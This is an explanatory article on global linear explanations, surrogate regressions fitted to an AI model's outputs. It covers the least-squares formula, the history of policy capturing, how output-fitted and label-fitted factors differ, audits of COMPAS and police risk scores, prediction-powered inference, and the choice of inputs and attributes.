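# Global linear explanations: fitting one set of factors to a model's outputs

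## What a global linear explanation is

A global linear explanation is a simplified description of an AI model as a single weighted sum. Multiplying each of a few input quantities by its weight and adding the results gives an estimate of what the model will predict. The weights are the same for every case. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people, use these sums for models whose own calculations are too long for anyone to follow. Such models include random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and neural networks.

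In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) trained a random forest to predict house prices from a dataset of 21,613 sales in King County, Washington. They explained its predictions using four attributes: the number of bathrooms, the living area, a grade for building quality and the age of the house. The explanation multiplies each attribute's value by a number called its factor. The factor for bathrooms is $17k, so bathrooms contribute 1.75 × $17k, or about $30k, for a house with 1.75 bathrooms (American listings count partial ones), and $51k for a house with three. The user sees a table with the four contributions, a fifth line called "adjustment" and the total. Next to the total are the random forest's own prediction and the percentage gap between the two.

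The adjustment can be a large negative number. Bo and colleagues print a complete sum for a variant of the explanation fitted only to houses under 2,500 square feet. For one 66-year-old house, the bathrooms contribute about $28k, the living area $96k, the age $160k and the grade $720k, and the adjustment subtracts $697k. The displayed total is $314k (the entries are rounded, so they do not quite add up), while the forest's price for a house with these attributes is $336k. This house's grade of 6 is the lowest on the scale that users saw, so every house's sum includes at least $720k for grade, and the adjustment removes the excess over what a grade of 6 could plausibly be worth. The adjustment is the estimate for an imaginary house with no bathrooms, no floor area, no age and a grade of zero.

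### The formula and the fit

In symbols, the estimate for one case is

ỹ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

where x₁ to xₚ are the values of the p attributes for that case, w₁ to wₚ are the factors, and w₀ is the intercept, the adjustment of the house example. The tilde marks ỹ as the explanation's estimate. The model's own output for the same case is ŷ, and the true outcome on record, here the price at which the house sold, is y.

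The factors come from a regression, and its target is ŷ. Bo and colleagues run the model on every case in the training data, write down its predictions, and choose the factors that make the mean squared error against those predictions as small as possible:

MSE = (1/n) × Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Here n is the number of cases, i runs over them, and Σ means "add up". The formula does not use the sale price y.

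For a sum of this kind the minimum has an exact solution, which any statistics package computes in one step. Let X be a table with one row per case and one column per attribute, plus a first column of ones for the intercept. Let ŷ now stand for the whole column of n outputs and w for the column of factors, intercept included. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the equations XᵀXw = Xᵀŷ, and solving them gives

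w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀŷ

where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns swapped and the exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse. The inverse exists only if no column of X is an exact combination of the others. With living area in square feet and again in square metres, infinitely many sets of factors would fit equally well.

For example, suppose the model prices three houses at $300k, $400k and $620k, and the only attribute is living area, in thousands of square feet. The formula then gives an intercept of $120k and a factor of $160k per thousand square feet.

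| Living area | Model's output | Explanation's estimate | Recorded sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300k | $280k | $350k |
| 2 | $400k | $440k | $380k |
| 3 | $620k | $600k | $600k |

The model's prices rise faster between the second and third house than between the first and second. A straight line cannot match this change in slope, so the estimates are $20k too low at both ends and $40k too high in the middle. These errors sum to zero, as the equations for w guarantee for any model over the cases used in the fit. An average error of zero on those cases is therefore not evidence that the explanation is accurate.

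### The terms

From here on, "model" means the AI system being explained, treated as a function that takes inputs and returns an output, such as a price, a probability or a score. A label is the true outcome recorded for a case, which many papers call ground truth. A surrogate is a simpler function trained to imitate the model's outputs. A global linear explanation is a surrogate that is a single weighted sum.

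"Global" means that the same sum has to work for all cases. A local explanation has to hold only near one case, and its factors may be quite different for the next. Bo and colleagues computed local explanations with LIME, a widely used program that fits a linear surrogate to cases resembling a given one. For the 66-year-old house above, the local factor for bathrooms is −$2.2k, while the global factor is +$17k. The local factor for grade is −$7.1k, so among similar houses a better grade goes with a slightly lower estimate. Neither bathroom figure is a mistake, since the local one applies only to houses like this one. The local sum comes within 0.1% of the forest's price for this house, but it can't be relied on for a mansion. A global explanation is therefore useful for understanding how the model makes predictions in general, and a local one for understanding why it made a particular prediction.

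Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs. Accuracy is how closely predictions match the labels. In the table of invented houses, the explanation differs from the model's output by $27k on average, which measures the explanation's faithfulness, and the model's output differs from the sale price by $30k on average, which measures the model's accuracy. The explanation differs from the sale price by $43k on average, which can't be calculated from the other two averages alone. In the King County data, the global explanation differed from the forest's output by about $68k on average, and the forest's output differed from the sale price by about $133k. A user can't judge whether a house would sell for the forest's price by how close the explanation is to that price.

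### Where the idea came from

Researchers were fitting regressions to people's decisions before machine learning existed. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, who proposed using linear models to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind". Psychologists took it up in the 1950s. They showed a judge, such as a doctor or an admissions officer, a series of cases described by the same few numerical variables, recorded the judgements, and regressed the judgements on the variables. The resulting weights became known as the judge's policy, and the technique as policy capturing.

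The theory behind it came from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* summarises his view as being that people judge from cues, which are pieces of information with only an uncertain relationship to the condition they are trying to assess. In the lens model, the cues stand between the judge and the world as a lens stands between the eye and an object. One can regress either the true outcomes or the judgements on the cues. Where the outcomes are known, one can then compare a doctor's weights with the "correct" ones.

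An equation ties the two sides together. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gives it in this form:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The left side, rₐ, is the correlation between the judgements and the true outcomes. Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear prediction of them from the cues, and Rₛ is the correlation between the judgements and the best linear prediction of them from the same cues. G is the correlation between the two linear predictions. C is the correlation between the residuals of the two regressions, so it picks up any valid knowledge that the judge uses in a non-linear way. If the judge is an AI model, the judgements are its outputs and the outcomes are the labels. Rₛ then measures the faithfulness of a linear explanation, and G measures how closely the linear fit to the outputs agrees with the linear fit to the labels.

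Goldberg applied the equation to ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using the 11 scores of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. He fitted a least-squares regression to each psychologist's ratings. On average, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The linear term of the equation comes to about 0.24 and the non-linear term to about 0.05, and their sum is close to the actual average correlation of 0.28. A weighted sum of the scores accounted for most of the psychologists' accuracy, although clinicians of the time thought the task depended on complicated patterns among the scores.

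Goldberg wanted better predictions, not explanations, in settings where nobody knows the outcomes and an ordinary regression on them is impossible. A judge's ratings vary with tiredness and distraction, and a regression on those ratings keeps the judge's policy while dropping the day-to-day noise. The models' predictions did correlate better with the true diagnoses than the psychologists' own ratings, 0.31 against 0.28 on average, and Dawes counts 26 of the 29 psychologists as beaten by their own models. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29, which removes most of the noise beforehand, the advantage disappeared (0.33 for the model, 0.35 for the averaged ratings). A linear surrogate for a trained random forest has no noise of this kind to remove, because the forest returns the same price for the same house every time. Whatever the surrogate leaves out is therefore part of how the forest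 behaves.

Others did want to describe the judge. According to its abstract, Hoffman's *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960) aimed to show that the clinician's complex and idiosyncratic process is capable of "rigorous investigation and description". As Dawes explains it, Hoffman used "paramorphic" to mean that a weighted average can simulate the judge's decisions even though the judge computes no such average, consciously or otherwise. Goldberg was more cautious, and thought it probably somewhat inappropriate to use these regressions to explain how clinicians combine cues, however well they predicted the judgements.

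Dawes and Corrigan (1974) found that random weights with the correct signs can predict outcomes about as well as weights fitted to a judge's predictions, which is a reason for caution in interpreting such weights one at a time. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) had already separated "actuarial" models, which regress the true outcome on the predictors, from "bootstrapping" models, which regress the judge's predictions on them. Dawes and Corrigan compared the bootstrapping models with sums whose weights were random except for their signs, averaging over ten thousand such sums for each data set. Dawes (1979) reports the results. In Goldberg's data, the random weights reached a correlation of 0.30 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the models of the judges and 0.34 for equal weights. In a study of students' grades at the University of Illinois, the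 figures were 0.51 for random weights, 0.50 for the models of the judges and 0.60 for equal weights.

The reason is that weighted sums of the same attributes tend to be similar. For example, if two attributes are uncorrelated and have equal spread, a sum that counts the first double and a sum that counts the second double still correlate at 0.80. This suited Goldberg's purpose, since rough weights were good enough, but it is a problem for an explanation. The user of a house-price table is meant to believe that a bathroom adds $17k rather than $35k, and a total that tracks the model fairly well is weak evidence for any single line of the table.

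Engineers also fit regressions to a model's outputs, but their purpose is speed. A simulation of airflow around a wing can take so long to run that a designer can't try thousands of shapes, so engineers run it at a limited number of settings and fit a formula that is quick to compute, in simple cases a low-order polynomial, to the results. They call this formula a metamodel, an emulator or a surrogate, and it need not be readable. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) distinguish these surrogates from the simplified, interpretable models used in explainable AI, and complain that the engineering kind often adds a second black box on top of the first.

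Readability became the aim when researchers wanted to imitate a neural network. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that describes a trained network by a decision tree. TREPAN first replaces the labels of the training examples with the classes that the network assigns, then grows the tree one split at a time. Because the network will classify any input, TREPAN can generate new examples where training data are scarce. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 examples before each split, more than a clinical psychologist would have agreed to judge. The procedure makes no assumptions about the inside of the network, and Craven and Shavlik suggested that it would work on other opaque systems too. They wanted trees that people could read, so that users could have grounds for confidence in a system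 and scientists could notice relationships in the data that the network had learned.

They also reported accuracy and fidelity separately, as percentages of test cases, and one of their four datasets shows why this is useful. The task was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The network was right on 90.6% of the test cases and the tree on 87.6%, but the tree agreed with the network on only 85.7%, so it matched the correct answers more often than it matched the network it was meant to describe.

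Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the tree is for. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* argues that accuracy is the key metric if the simple model will replace the black box, which is then only a means of building the simple model. Bo and colleagues still use the random forest to set the prices, so their explanation has to come close to the forest's price for a house even when that price is wrong.

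## Why fit to the model's outputs and not to the true outcomes

Bo and colleagues fitted their factors to the random forest's predictions for the King County data. Anyone with the data could run the same regression on the recorded sale prices instead. The resulting table of factors would look just like the one users see, and it might be more useful to someone selling a house. How much the choice matters depends entirely on the model's errors, and a little algebra gives the exact difference between the two sets of factors.

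### The difference between the two fits

Least squares is linear in its target. If a target is the sum of two columns of numbers, its factors are the sum of the factors that the two columns give separately. The reason is that the least-squares formula multiplies the target by a matrix, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, which depends only on the attributes. Now let e be the column of the model's errors, label minus output, so that y = ŷ + e. Then

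(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀŷ + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe

or, in words:

label-fitted factors = output-fitted factors + factors of a regression of the errors on the attributes

The equation holds exactly, including for the intercept, as long as all three regressions use the same cases and attributes. Neither the model nor the housing market has to be linear.

Economists know this equation as a result about measurement error. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) states it for researchers who use a language model to classify texts and then regress its outputs on other variables. It traces the result to Bound and colleagues (1994). The 2024 paper defines the error as output minus true label, the reverse of the definition here, so the last term has the opposite sign.

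Four invented houses show the equation at work.

| Living area (thousand sq ft) | Model's output | Label | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $220k | $210k | −$10k |
| 2 | $300k | $290k | −$10k |
| 3 | $380k | $410k | +$30k |
| 4 | $460k | $490k | +$30k |

This model predicts $140k plus $80k per thousand square feet, and a regression on its outputs recovers exactly those two numbers. A regression on the labels gives $110k plus $96k per thousand square feet. The difference between the two fits equals a regression of the errors (label minus output) on living area, which has an intercept of −$30k and a slope of $16k per thousand square feet.

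The $96k factor describes the market fairly well but is wrong for the model. For the largest house, the label-fitted line gives $494k, which is close to the sale price but $34k more than the model's price. The model underprices large houses, which their owners would want to know. Fitting to the labels hides this error because it gives the market's factor instead of the model's.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, created faults of this kind on purpose. They trained eight models on patients from a large stroke trial, some to predict death within six months and the others to predict death or dependency, and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimates a subgroup's risk by a fixed amount, another reverses the effect of an established risk factor such as age, and the third has a jump in its predictions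 at an arbitrary cut point. Each flaw is a function added to the model's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. The patients' outcomes stay the same, so regressing them on the attributes gives identical factors for a clean model and its flawed copies. If the log-odds are regressed on the attributes instead, each flaw changes the factors by exactly the amounts found by regressing the flaw itself on the attributes.

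OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited each flawed copy three times. It could query the copy for predictions but saw no outcomes, and it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script that Liu and Yang had written for these kinds of flaw found all 24. Many of the problems the language model reported were false or trivial, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that could be checked failed a test against the audited model's average behaviour. Its surrogates were also much longer than a global linear explanation, with a median of 128 terms that included thresholds and products of two attributes, so the experiment is better evidence for fitting to outputs than for fitting a short sum.

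### When the two fits agree

The two sets of factors are equal when the model's errors are uncorrelated with every attribute in the explanation. The intercepts are equal too if the errors also average zero.

A model fitted by ordinary least squares meets both conditions on its own training data if it has an intercept and includes the attributes among its terms. If its errors still rose with living area, a larger coefficient for living area would reduce the squared error, but the fit has already minimized that error. For example, when a linear model with ten attributes, including living area, is explained with living area alone, its outputs and the labels give the same factor on the training data. An ordinary logistic regression has the same property if the two targets are its predicted probabilities and the labels coded as 0 and 1. An ideal model that returned the true average price for every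 combination of inputs would also have this property on any large sample of houses.

The two fits also agree on the training data if the model has memorised the training labels, because its errors there are zero. They can still differ on new cases, so agreement on the training data is weak evidence of how good a model is.

Most models that people want explained come with no such guarantee. Many training methods shrink coefficients to keep them stable, which is known as regularisation. Ridge regression, for example, minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on the squared slope. On the four houses, ordinary least squares divides 480 (the summed products of the deviations of area and price from their means) by 5 (the summed squared deviations of area), which gives $96k. A ridge penalty with weight 1 raises the divisor to 6 and gives $80k. Correctly applying a standard method to the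 true prices could therefore have produced the invented model's slope, even though the model misprices those houses.

The two fits can differ for other reasons. A random forest averages the prices of similar houses, which tends to pull its predictions for the most expensive ones towards the middle. A neural network whose training stopped too early may not have reached the best slope. A points system that a committee wrote by hand need not resemble any regression on outcomes. If large houses become more expensive after the model is trained, a regression on the new sales will pick up the change, but the model will keep adding $80k until someone retrains it.

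Even when a model is highly accurate, factors fitted to its outputs can differ from factors fitted to the true outcomes. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a bound on the model's error limits this difference, but that errors within the bound can still vary with the attributes in a way that shifts the factors. For example, a model that is never more than $30k off can still systematically undervalue large houses.

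A second reason to fit to the model's outputs is that true outcomes are noisy. Two identical houses can sell at different prices because one of the sellers was in a hurry. Suppose that sale prices scatter around the average for their size with a standard deviation of $50k, and that living areas have a standard deviation of one thousand square feet. With 100 sales, a factor fitted to the sale prices then has a standard error of about $50k/√100 = $5k per thousand square feet. The outputs don't contain this scatter, so any two houses of different size are enough to recover the invented model's $80k exactly. If a model's prices follow a curve, the factor still depends on which houses are in the sample, because no single line matches the whole curve, but it no longer depends on the scatter in sale prices. Fitting to the outputs also lets the researcher include houses that have never been sold.

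A fit to the model's outputs should still include noise that the model learned during training, because that noise affects its predictions. If one unusual sale led the model to predict low prices for houses with three bathrooms, it will do the same for new houses.

### Fitting both and reading the difference

An auditor who has both outputs and labels can run both regressions and compare them to learn about the model. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) turned this into a method for scores whose formulas are secret in *Distill-and-Compare*. They assumed that the auditor can't query the model and has only a dataset with the scores, the true outcomes and some or all of the attributes. They used this dataset to train a "mimic model" to reproduce the scores and an "outcome model" to predict the outcomes.

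Both were additive models, which give each attribute a curve instead of a single factor, so the contribution of age, for instance, can rise and then fall. Because the contributions add up, the auditor can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's and put a confidence interval around the difference. The difference can be read much like a regression of the errors, though it is not exactly one because the outcome model is a logistic fit. Where the mimic's curve for an attribute lies above the outcome model's, the score assigns more risk than the outcomes warrant.

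Tan and colleagues first tested the method on a score whose weights they knew. Other researchers had proposed this score to estimate the chance that a person stopped by the New York police carries a weapon: three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues computed it for 126,457 stops with 40 attributes. The mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave zero to everything else, as expected, because the score is itself a weighted sum. A regression on whether the police found a weapon would not be expected to return these weights.

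A harder test used data that the Chicago police had published on their score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The data contain 16 attributes, but the police stated that the score uses only eight of them. The mimic model, trained on all 16, gave weight to those eight and almost none to the others. The outcome model gave weight to the unused attributes, which include race and sex, because they help to predict shootings. An auditor who had fitted a model only to the outcomes might have wrongly accused the police of using those attributes in the score.

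Before comparing the curves, the auditor has to put the scores and the outcomes on the same scale. The Chicago score runs up to 500, but the actual risk hardly changes below about 350 and then climbs steeply. Tan and colleagues therefore learned an increasing curve that converts the score into log-odds of the outcome, and trained the mimic model on the converted score. They did the same for the loan ratings of Lending Club, an online lender. Their other two scores already had a straight-line relationship with the outcomes.

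This calibration can hide model errors, as the four houses show. Regressing the labels on the outputs gives a conversion of 1.2 times the output minus $58k. The converted outputs rise by 1.2 × 80 = $96k per thousand square feet, the same as the label fit, so they no longer show that the model underprices large houses. A price in dollars needs no conversion, so an auditor should not calibrate it. A risk score without a natural unit does need one, and the comparison can then reveal only errors that differ between people with the same score.

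The best-known score in the study was COMPAS, a proprietary prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores and outcomes for fewer than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. The mimic and outcome models showed similar effects for prior offences but differed on race, with COMPAS rating African Americans as higher risk, and white defendants as lower risk, than the outcomes suggested. COMPAS also overstated the risk of women and understated that of men. The mimic model predicted low risk for 18- and 19-year-olds, while in the outcome model risk seemed to be highest for the young.

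Each of these differences has more than one possible explanation. Tan and colleagues point out that only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, and that historical discrimination may have biased the recorded outcomes. If it did, the gap between score and outcomes is smaller or larger than the gap between score and actual behaviour. The COMPAS formula may also use attributes that ProPublica never obtained.

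They devised a test for this last possibility. If the score uses a missing attribute that also helps predict the outcome, both models should make large errors on the same people, because neither model has that attribute. The auditor checks whether the sizes of the two models' errors are correlated. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, while for the other three scores the intervals included zero or came within 0.01 of it. The test would not detect an attribute that the score uses but that doesn't help predict the outcome.

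Other results also suggest that the mimic models lacked attributes that COMPAS uses. None of them, not even a random forest, had a typical error below about 2 points on the COMPAS scale of 1 to 10. Training the mimic on an extra 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, since more cases can't make up for a missing attribute. The COMPAS comparison therefore deserves much less confidence than the one for Chicago. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) adds that the score seems to depend nonlinearly on age, contrary to the COMPAS documentation, so a single factor for age would have described it poorly even if no attributes were missing.

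A shift in the world can show up in such a comparison, as it did for Lending Club. Among its loans from 2007 to 2011, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than in later years. The effect was much smaller in the mimic model than in the outcome model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have updated its ratings cautiously and with a delay.

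### A faithful surrogate can predict badly

If the two fits differ, the line fitted to the outputs must predict the labels less well than the line fitted to the labels on the cases used for fitting, because the label-fitted line is the best linear predictor of the labels on those cases. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measured how large this loss can be. Its "linearity score" for a neural network is the R² of the best linear surrogate against the network's outputs, where R² is the share of a target's variance that a fit reproduces.

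The first example is a network trained on the curve y = x·sin(x), with some noise, for x between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. The network reached an R² of 0.98 against the labels, but its linearity score was −0.01. A linear explanation of this network would give only its average output.

The second dataset contained medical insurance costs. The linear surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's outputs, so the network was close to linear. Against the true costs, R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to those costs, and 0.67 for the surrogate. Eshbaugh concludes that the network outperforms a simple linear model because of behaviour that the surrogate misses.

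The identity shows that non-linearity can't explain the whole drop from 0.87 to 0.67. A line fitted to the labels also misses everything non-linear, yet it reaches 0.78. If the network's errors had been uncorrelated with the attributes, the surrogate would have been that same line and would also have reached 0.78, however much non-linear structure the network had learned. Non-linearity can account for the drop from 0.87 to 0.78, but the further drop to 0.67 has to come from a linear pattern in the network's errors.

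If all the figures come from one sample, they determine the size of that pattern. On the sample used for fitting, the squared error of any other line exceeds that of the label-fitted line by exactly the squared distance between the two lines. By the identity, the difference between the label-fitted line and the network-fitted line is what a regression of the network's errors on the attributes would predict. The linear pattern in the errors therefore amounts to 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11 of the variance of the labels, while all of the network's errors together amount to 1 − 0.87 = 0.13. Most of the network's error would then be a weighted sum of its inputs, and adding a linear correction to its predictions would raise its R² from 0.87 to about 0.98.

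That is hard to believe of medical costs, which depend on accidents and illnesses that nobody could predict from a list of attributes. The figures also imply an implausibly large variance for the network's outputs. No linear function of the attributes can reproduce 0.22 of the labels' variance. If the network's error outside the linear pattern is only 0.02 of the labels' variance, the non-linear part of its outputs must be at least (√0.22 − √0.02)² ≈ 0.11 of that variance. But a linearity score of 0.92 means that the non-linear part is only 0.08 of the outputs' own variance. The outputs' variance would therefore have to be at least about 1.3 times that of the labels (rounding could bring this down to about 1), whereas the predictions of a well-fitted model vary less than the labels do.

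A more likely explanation is that the figures come from cases that weren't used for fitting. A least-squares line with an intercept can't have a negative R² on the cases it was fitted to, so the −0.01 in the first experiment suggests that Eshbaugh scored his models on separate cases, where the arithmetic above holds only approximately. Poor training could also explain the figures. His networks trained for between 50 and 200 passes through the data, and a network that stopped before reaching its best fit could well have errors with a strong linear pattern. Regressing the network's errors on the attributes would help to decide between these explanations. Until someone does that, the 0.67 is weak evidence about linear surrogates in general, but Eshbaugh is right that a faithful surrogate needn't be accurate.

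His third experiment supports the warning more directly. He trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of incomes, fitted the linear surrogate to the network's outputs, and then tested both on the poorest and richest tenths. The surrogate was about equally faithful to the network for middle and high incomes, with an R² of around 0.65. For middle incomes, the network predicted prices better than the surrogate, with a typical error of $52,000 against $72,000. For high incomes, which were outside the network's training data, the network's error rose to $93,000 and the surrogate's was $84,000. The surrogate was therefore the better predictor of prices for high incomes, even though it described the network about as well as it did for middle incomes. For low incomes, the surrogate's R² against the network fell to 0.29, but the network still predicted prices more accurately.

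### When the truth is the target

Some researchers use a model's outputs to learn about the world. For example, they may want to estimate the effect of age on income when they have true incomes for a few hundred people and predicted incomes for hundreds of thousands. For this purpose, factors fitted to the outputs are biased, and the bias equals the coefficients from regressing the difference between output and true outcome (output minus truth) on the attributes. Ludwig and colleagues write, "We care about the underlying economic concept, not the LLM's outputs."

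A model can be a misleading source of facts. The models in the stroke study had learned some noise, so an accurate description of them included that noise. In the eight clean models, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships that a doctor would not have expected. When Liu and Yang looked for them in patients who had joined the trial later, 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of attributes. A conventional scan of the training data produced a shorter list of its strongest candidates, and 28% of those held. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also passed a check on the training data, the two sources did about equally well (33% and 30%).

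The remedy is to estimate the missing term of the identity from the cases that do have labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, compute

corrected factors = output-fitted factors on the many unlabelled cases + factors of the errors on the few labelled cases

The method also gives a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in both terms. With many unlabelled cases, the first term is nearly exact, so the precision depends mainly on the second. The method is more precise than an ordinary regression on the labelled cases if the model's errors vary less than the labels.

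This method would gain nothing for the invented house prices, because the model's outputs contain no information beyond living area. The first term is $80k no matter how many extra houses the model prices, and the second is $16k, so the sum is the same $96k that the four labels give on their own. A model helps when it also uses inputs that are not in the regression, such as location, and can predict part of what would otherwise look like noise.

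Angelopoulos and colleagues regressed income on age and sex in Californian census data from 2019, combining true incomes with predictions from a model trained on the previous year's data. They needed 177 true incomes to establish that income rises by more than $800 with each year of age, compared with 282 without the predictions. They also related chemical modifications of proteins to disordered regions in the proteins' structure, which the AI system AlphaFold had predicted, and needed 316 true labels instead of 799. In all seven of their applications, the confidence interval computed from the model's outputs alone missed the true value. With AlphaFold's predictions, that interval was far too narrow and overstated the association.

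Ludwig and colleagues tested the same correction on the topics of bills in the US Congress, which trained annotators had labelled. They had four language models assign the topics under various prompts, and regressed the assigned topics on facts about each bill, such as the party of its sponsor. For most combinations of model, prompt and regression, the factors were substantially biased. They then used the annotators' labels for 250 of 5,000 bills to estimate the bias, and subtracted it. (Their formula has a plus sign, but they describe subtracting, which is right for errors defined as output minus label.) The corrected factors were close to unbiased throughout, and on average more precise than factors fitted to the 250 labels alone.

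According to *PPI++* (2023), a refinement of the method, the original method's intervals can be wider than those from the labels alone when the model is inaccurate. *PPI++* therefore uses the data to set how much weight the predictions get, which can be zero. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), researchers who skip the correction and treat predictions as labels overestimate their chance of detecting an effect and plan samples that are too small.

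## Choosing inputs, attributes and output scale, and fitting the factors

A regression on a model's outputs needs no true outcomes, so anyone who can run the model, or who has a record of its past outputs, can fit a global linear explanation. The steps are:

1. Collect inputs of the kind that the explanation should describe, and set some of them aside, for example one in five.
2. Run the model on all of them and record its outputs. If the inputs came with labels, discard the labels.
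3. Choose a few attributes and express each as a number.
4. Choose the scale of the output, such as dollars, a probability or log-odds, and convert the outputs to it.
5. Fit the factors on the remaining four fifths of the inputs. With squared error, the formula w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀŷ does this in one step.
6. Use the factors to estimate the outputs for the inputs set aside, and compare the estimates with what the model returned.

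Steps 1, 3 and 4 involve choices, so two people can correctly follow the procedure on the same model and get quite different factors.

Step 6 needs separate inputs because the fit has adjusted the factors to the cases it used. This makes almost no difference with five coefficients and 17,000 houses, but with 40 attributes and 60 queries, the sum would look far more faithful on those 60 cases than on any others. The separate inputs also shouldn't be used to choose the attributes. They don't need labels unless someone, such as an insurer, plans to use the surrogate in place of the model. In that case, according to the Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, the insurer needs separate test data to measure how much predictive power the surrogate has lost.

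### Which inputs to use

The inputs are usually the model's own training data, as in the house-price study. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, allow either training data without its labels or new unlabelled data. Training data is convenient and contains only realistic cases, but a model often treats cases it was trained on differently from new ones. For example, a random forest's price for a house in its training data is pulled towards that house's sale price, so an explanation fitted to these outputs partly describes what the forest has memorised.

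Using new data from the setting where the model will be used avoids this problem. A bank that buys a credit model trained on another bank's customers can run it on its own applicants, and the factors then describe how the model treats those applicants. They may not describe how it treats other lenders' applicants, because the factors of a non-linear model depend on the mix of cases used to fit them.

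The third option is to make up the inputs, most simply by drawing each attribute's value at random between a minimum and a maximum. Random draws leave gaps and clusters, so engineers prefer designs that spread the points more evenly. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) names two common ones. A Latin hypercube cuts each attribute's range into as many slices as there are points and puts exactly one point in each slice. A Sobol sequence places each new point so that the whole set fills the space evenly. *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) queries a model at Sobol points, then fits separate linear models to different regions. It takes each attribute's range from the training data or from the user. Its stated limitations are that it assumes all attributes are continuous and needs many queries at the start.

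Evenly spread points give every combination of values the same weight, however rare it is. Suppose living areas run from 500 to 10,500 square feet, but nine houses in ten are below 3,500. Then 70% of the generated houses are larger than that, and the factors mostly describe how the model prices very large houses. Evenly spread points suit an engineer designing a wing, who may choose any shape within the limits, but not a person who wants to know how the model prices ordinary houses.

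Some generated combinations can't occur. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The paper is about methods that shuffle one attribute's values among the cases, but drawing attributes independently can produce the same combinations. The model still returns an output for a retired child, and a regression will use it, although training never corrected the model's behaviour on such inputs. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) identifies flexible models' extrapolation to such cases as a significant source of error in measures of attribute importance.

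Borgonovo and colleagues propose a way to generate more realistic values. They first convert each attribute to normal scores, the values that its ranks would have in a normal distribution. They then predict one attribute's score from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the cases, add the shuffled errors to the predictions and convert the results to the original units. In an example with two attributes that correlate at 0.95, ordinary shuffling produces points far from any real case, while their method keeps the new points among the real ones. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the originals if the attributes depend on each other as jointly normal variables do (a Gaussian copula). They designed the method to measure importance, but the new cases could also be used to fit a regression.

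Realistic inputs can contain strongly correlated attributes, whose effects are hard to separate by regression. If two attributes correlate at 0.95, each estimated factor has about ten times the variance it would have with uncorrelated attributes (1/(1 − 0.95²)). Drawing the attributes independently avoids this problem, but only by including combinations that never occur. Real inputs are usually the better choice for an explanation that people will apply to real cases, and a wide margin of error on the two factors then correctly reflects the uncertainty about their separate effects.

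Sometimes the auditor can't choose the inputs, as when Tan and colleagues audited risk scores from models they couldn't query. Recorded pairs of inputs and outputs are enough for least squares, but the auditor can't fill gaps in the data. Only 0.5% of the people in the COMPAS data were over 70, so any claim about how the score treats old people is based on a few dozen cases. If an attribute has the same value for everyone in the data, its column is a multiple of the intercept's column, so the fit can't determine its factor. The auditor also can't test a suspicion by changing one attribute of a case and running the model again.

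### Choosing a few attributes

Bo and colleagues reduced the 22 features of the King County data to four to limit the mental effort for users. They likewise kept four of the 14 features in a heart disease dataset (age, resting blood pressure, cholesterol and maximum heart rate) and four of the seven in a dataset on cars' fuel consumption.

For a fixed number of attributes, the best set is the one whose regression has the smallest squared error against the model's outputs. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large problem. But there are only 7,315 ways to choose four attributes out of 22, and a computer can run that many small regressions in seconds. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten out of 100, which is too many to try one by one, so a problem of that size needs a shortcut or a more efficient search.

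Stepwise selection starts with no attributes and repeatedly adds the one that reduces the error most, until the table is long enough. It can miss attributes that are useful only together. If a credit model uses income minus spending, and people who earn more also spend more, neither attribute predicts the output well alone, so stepwise selection may add neither.

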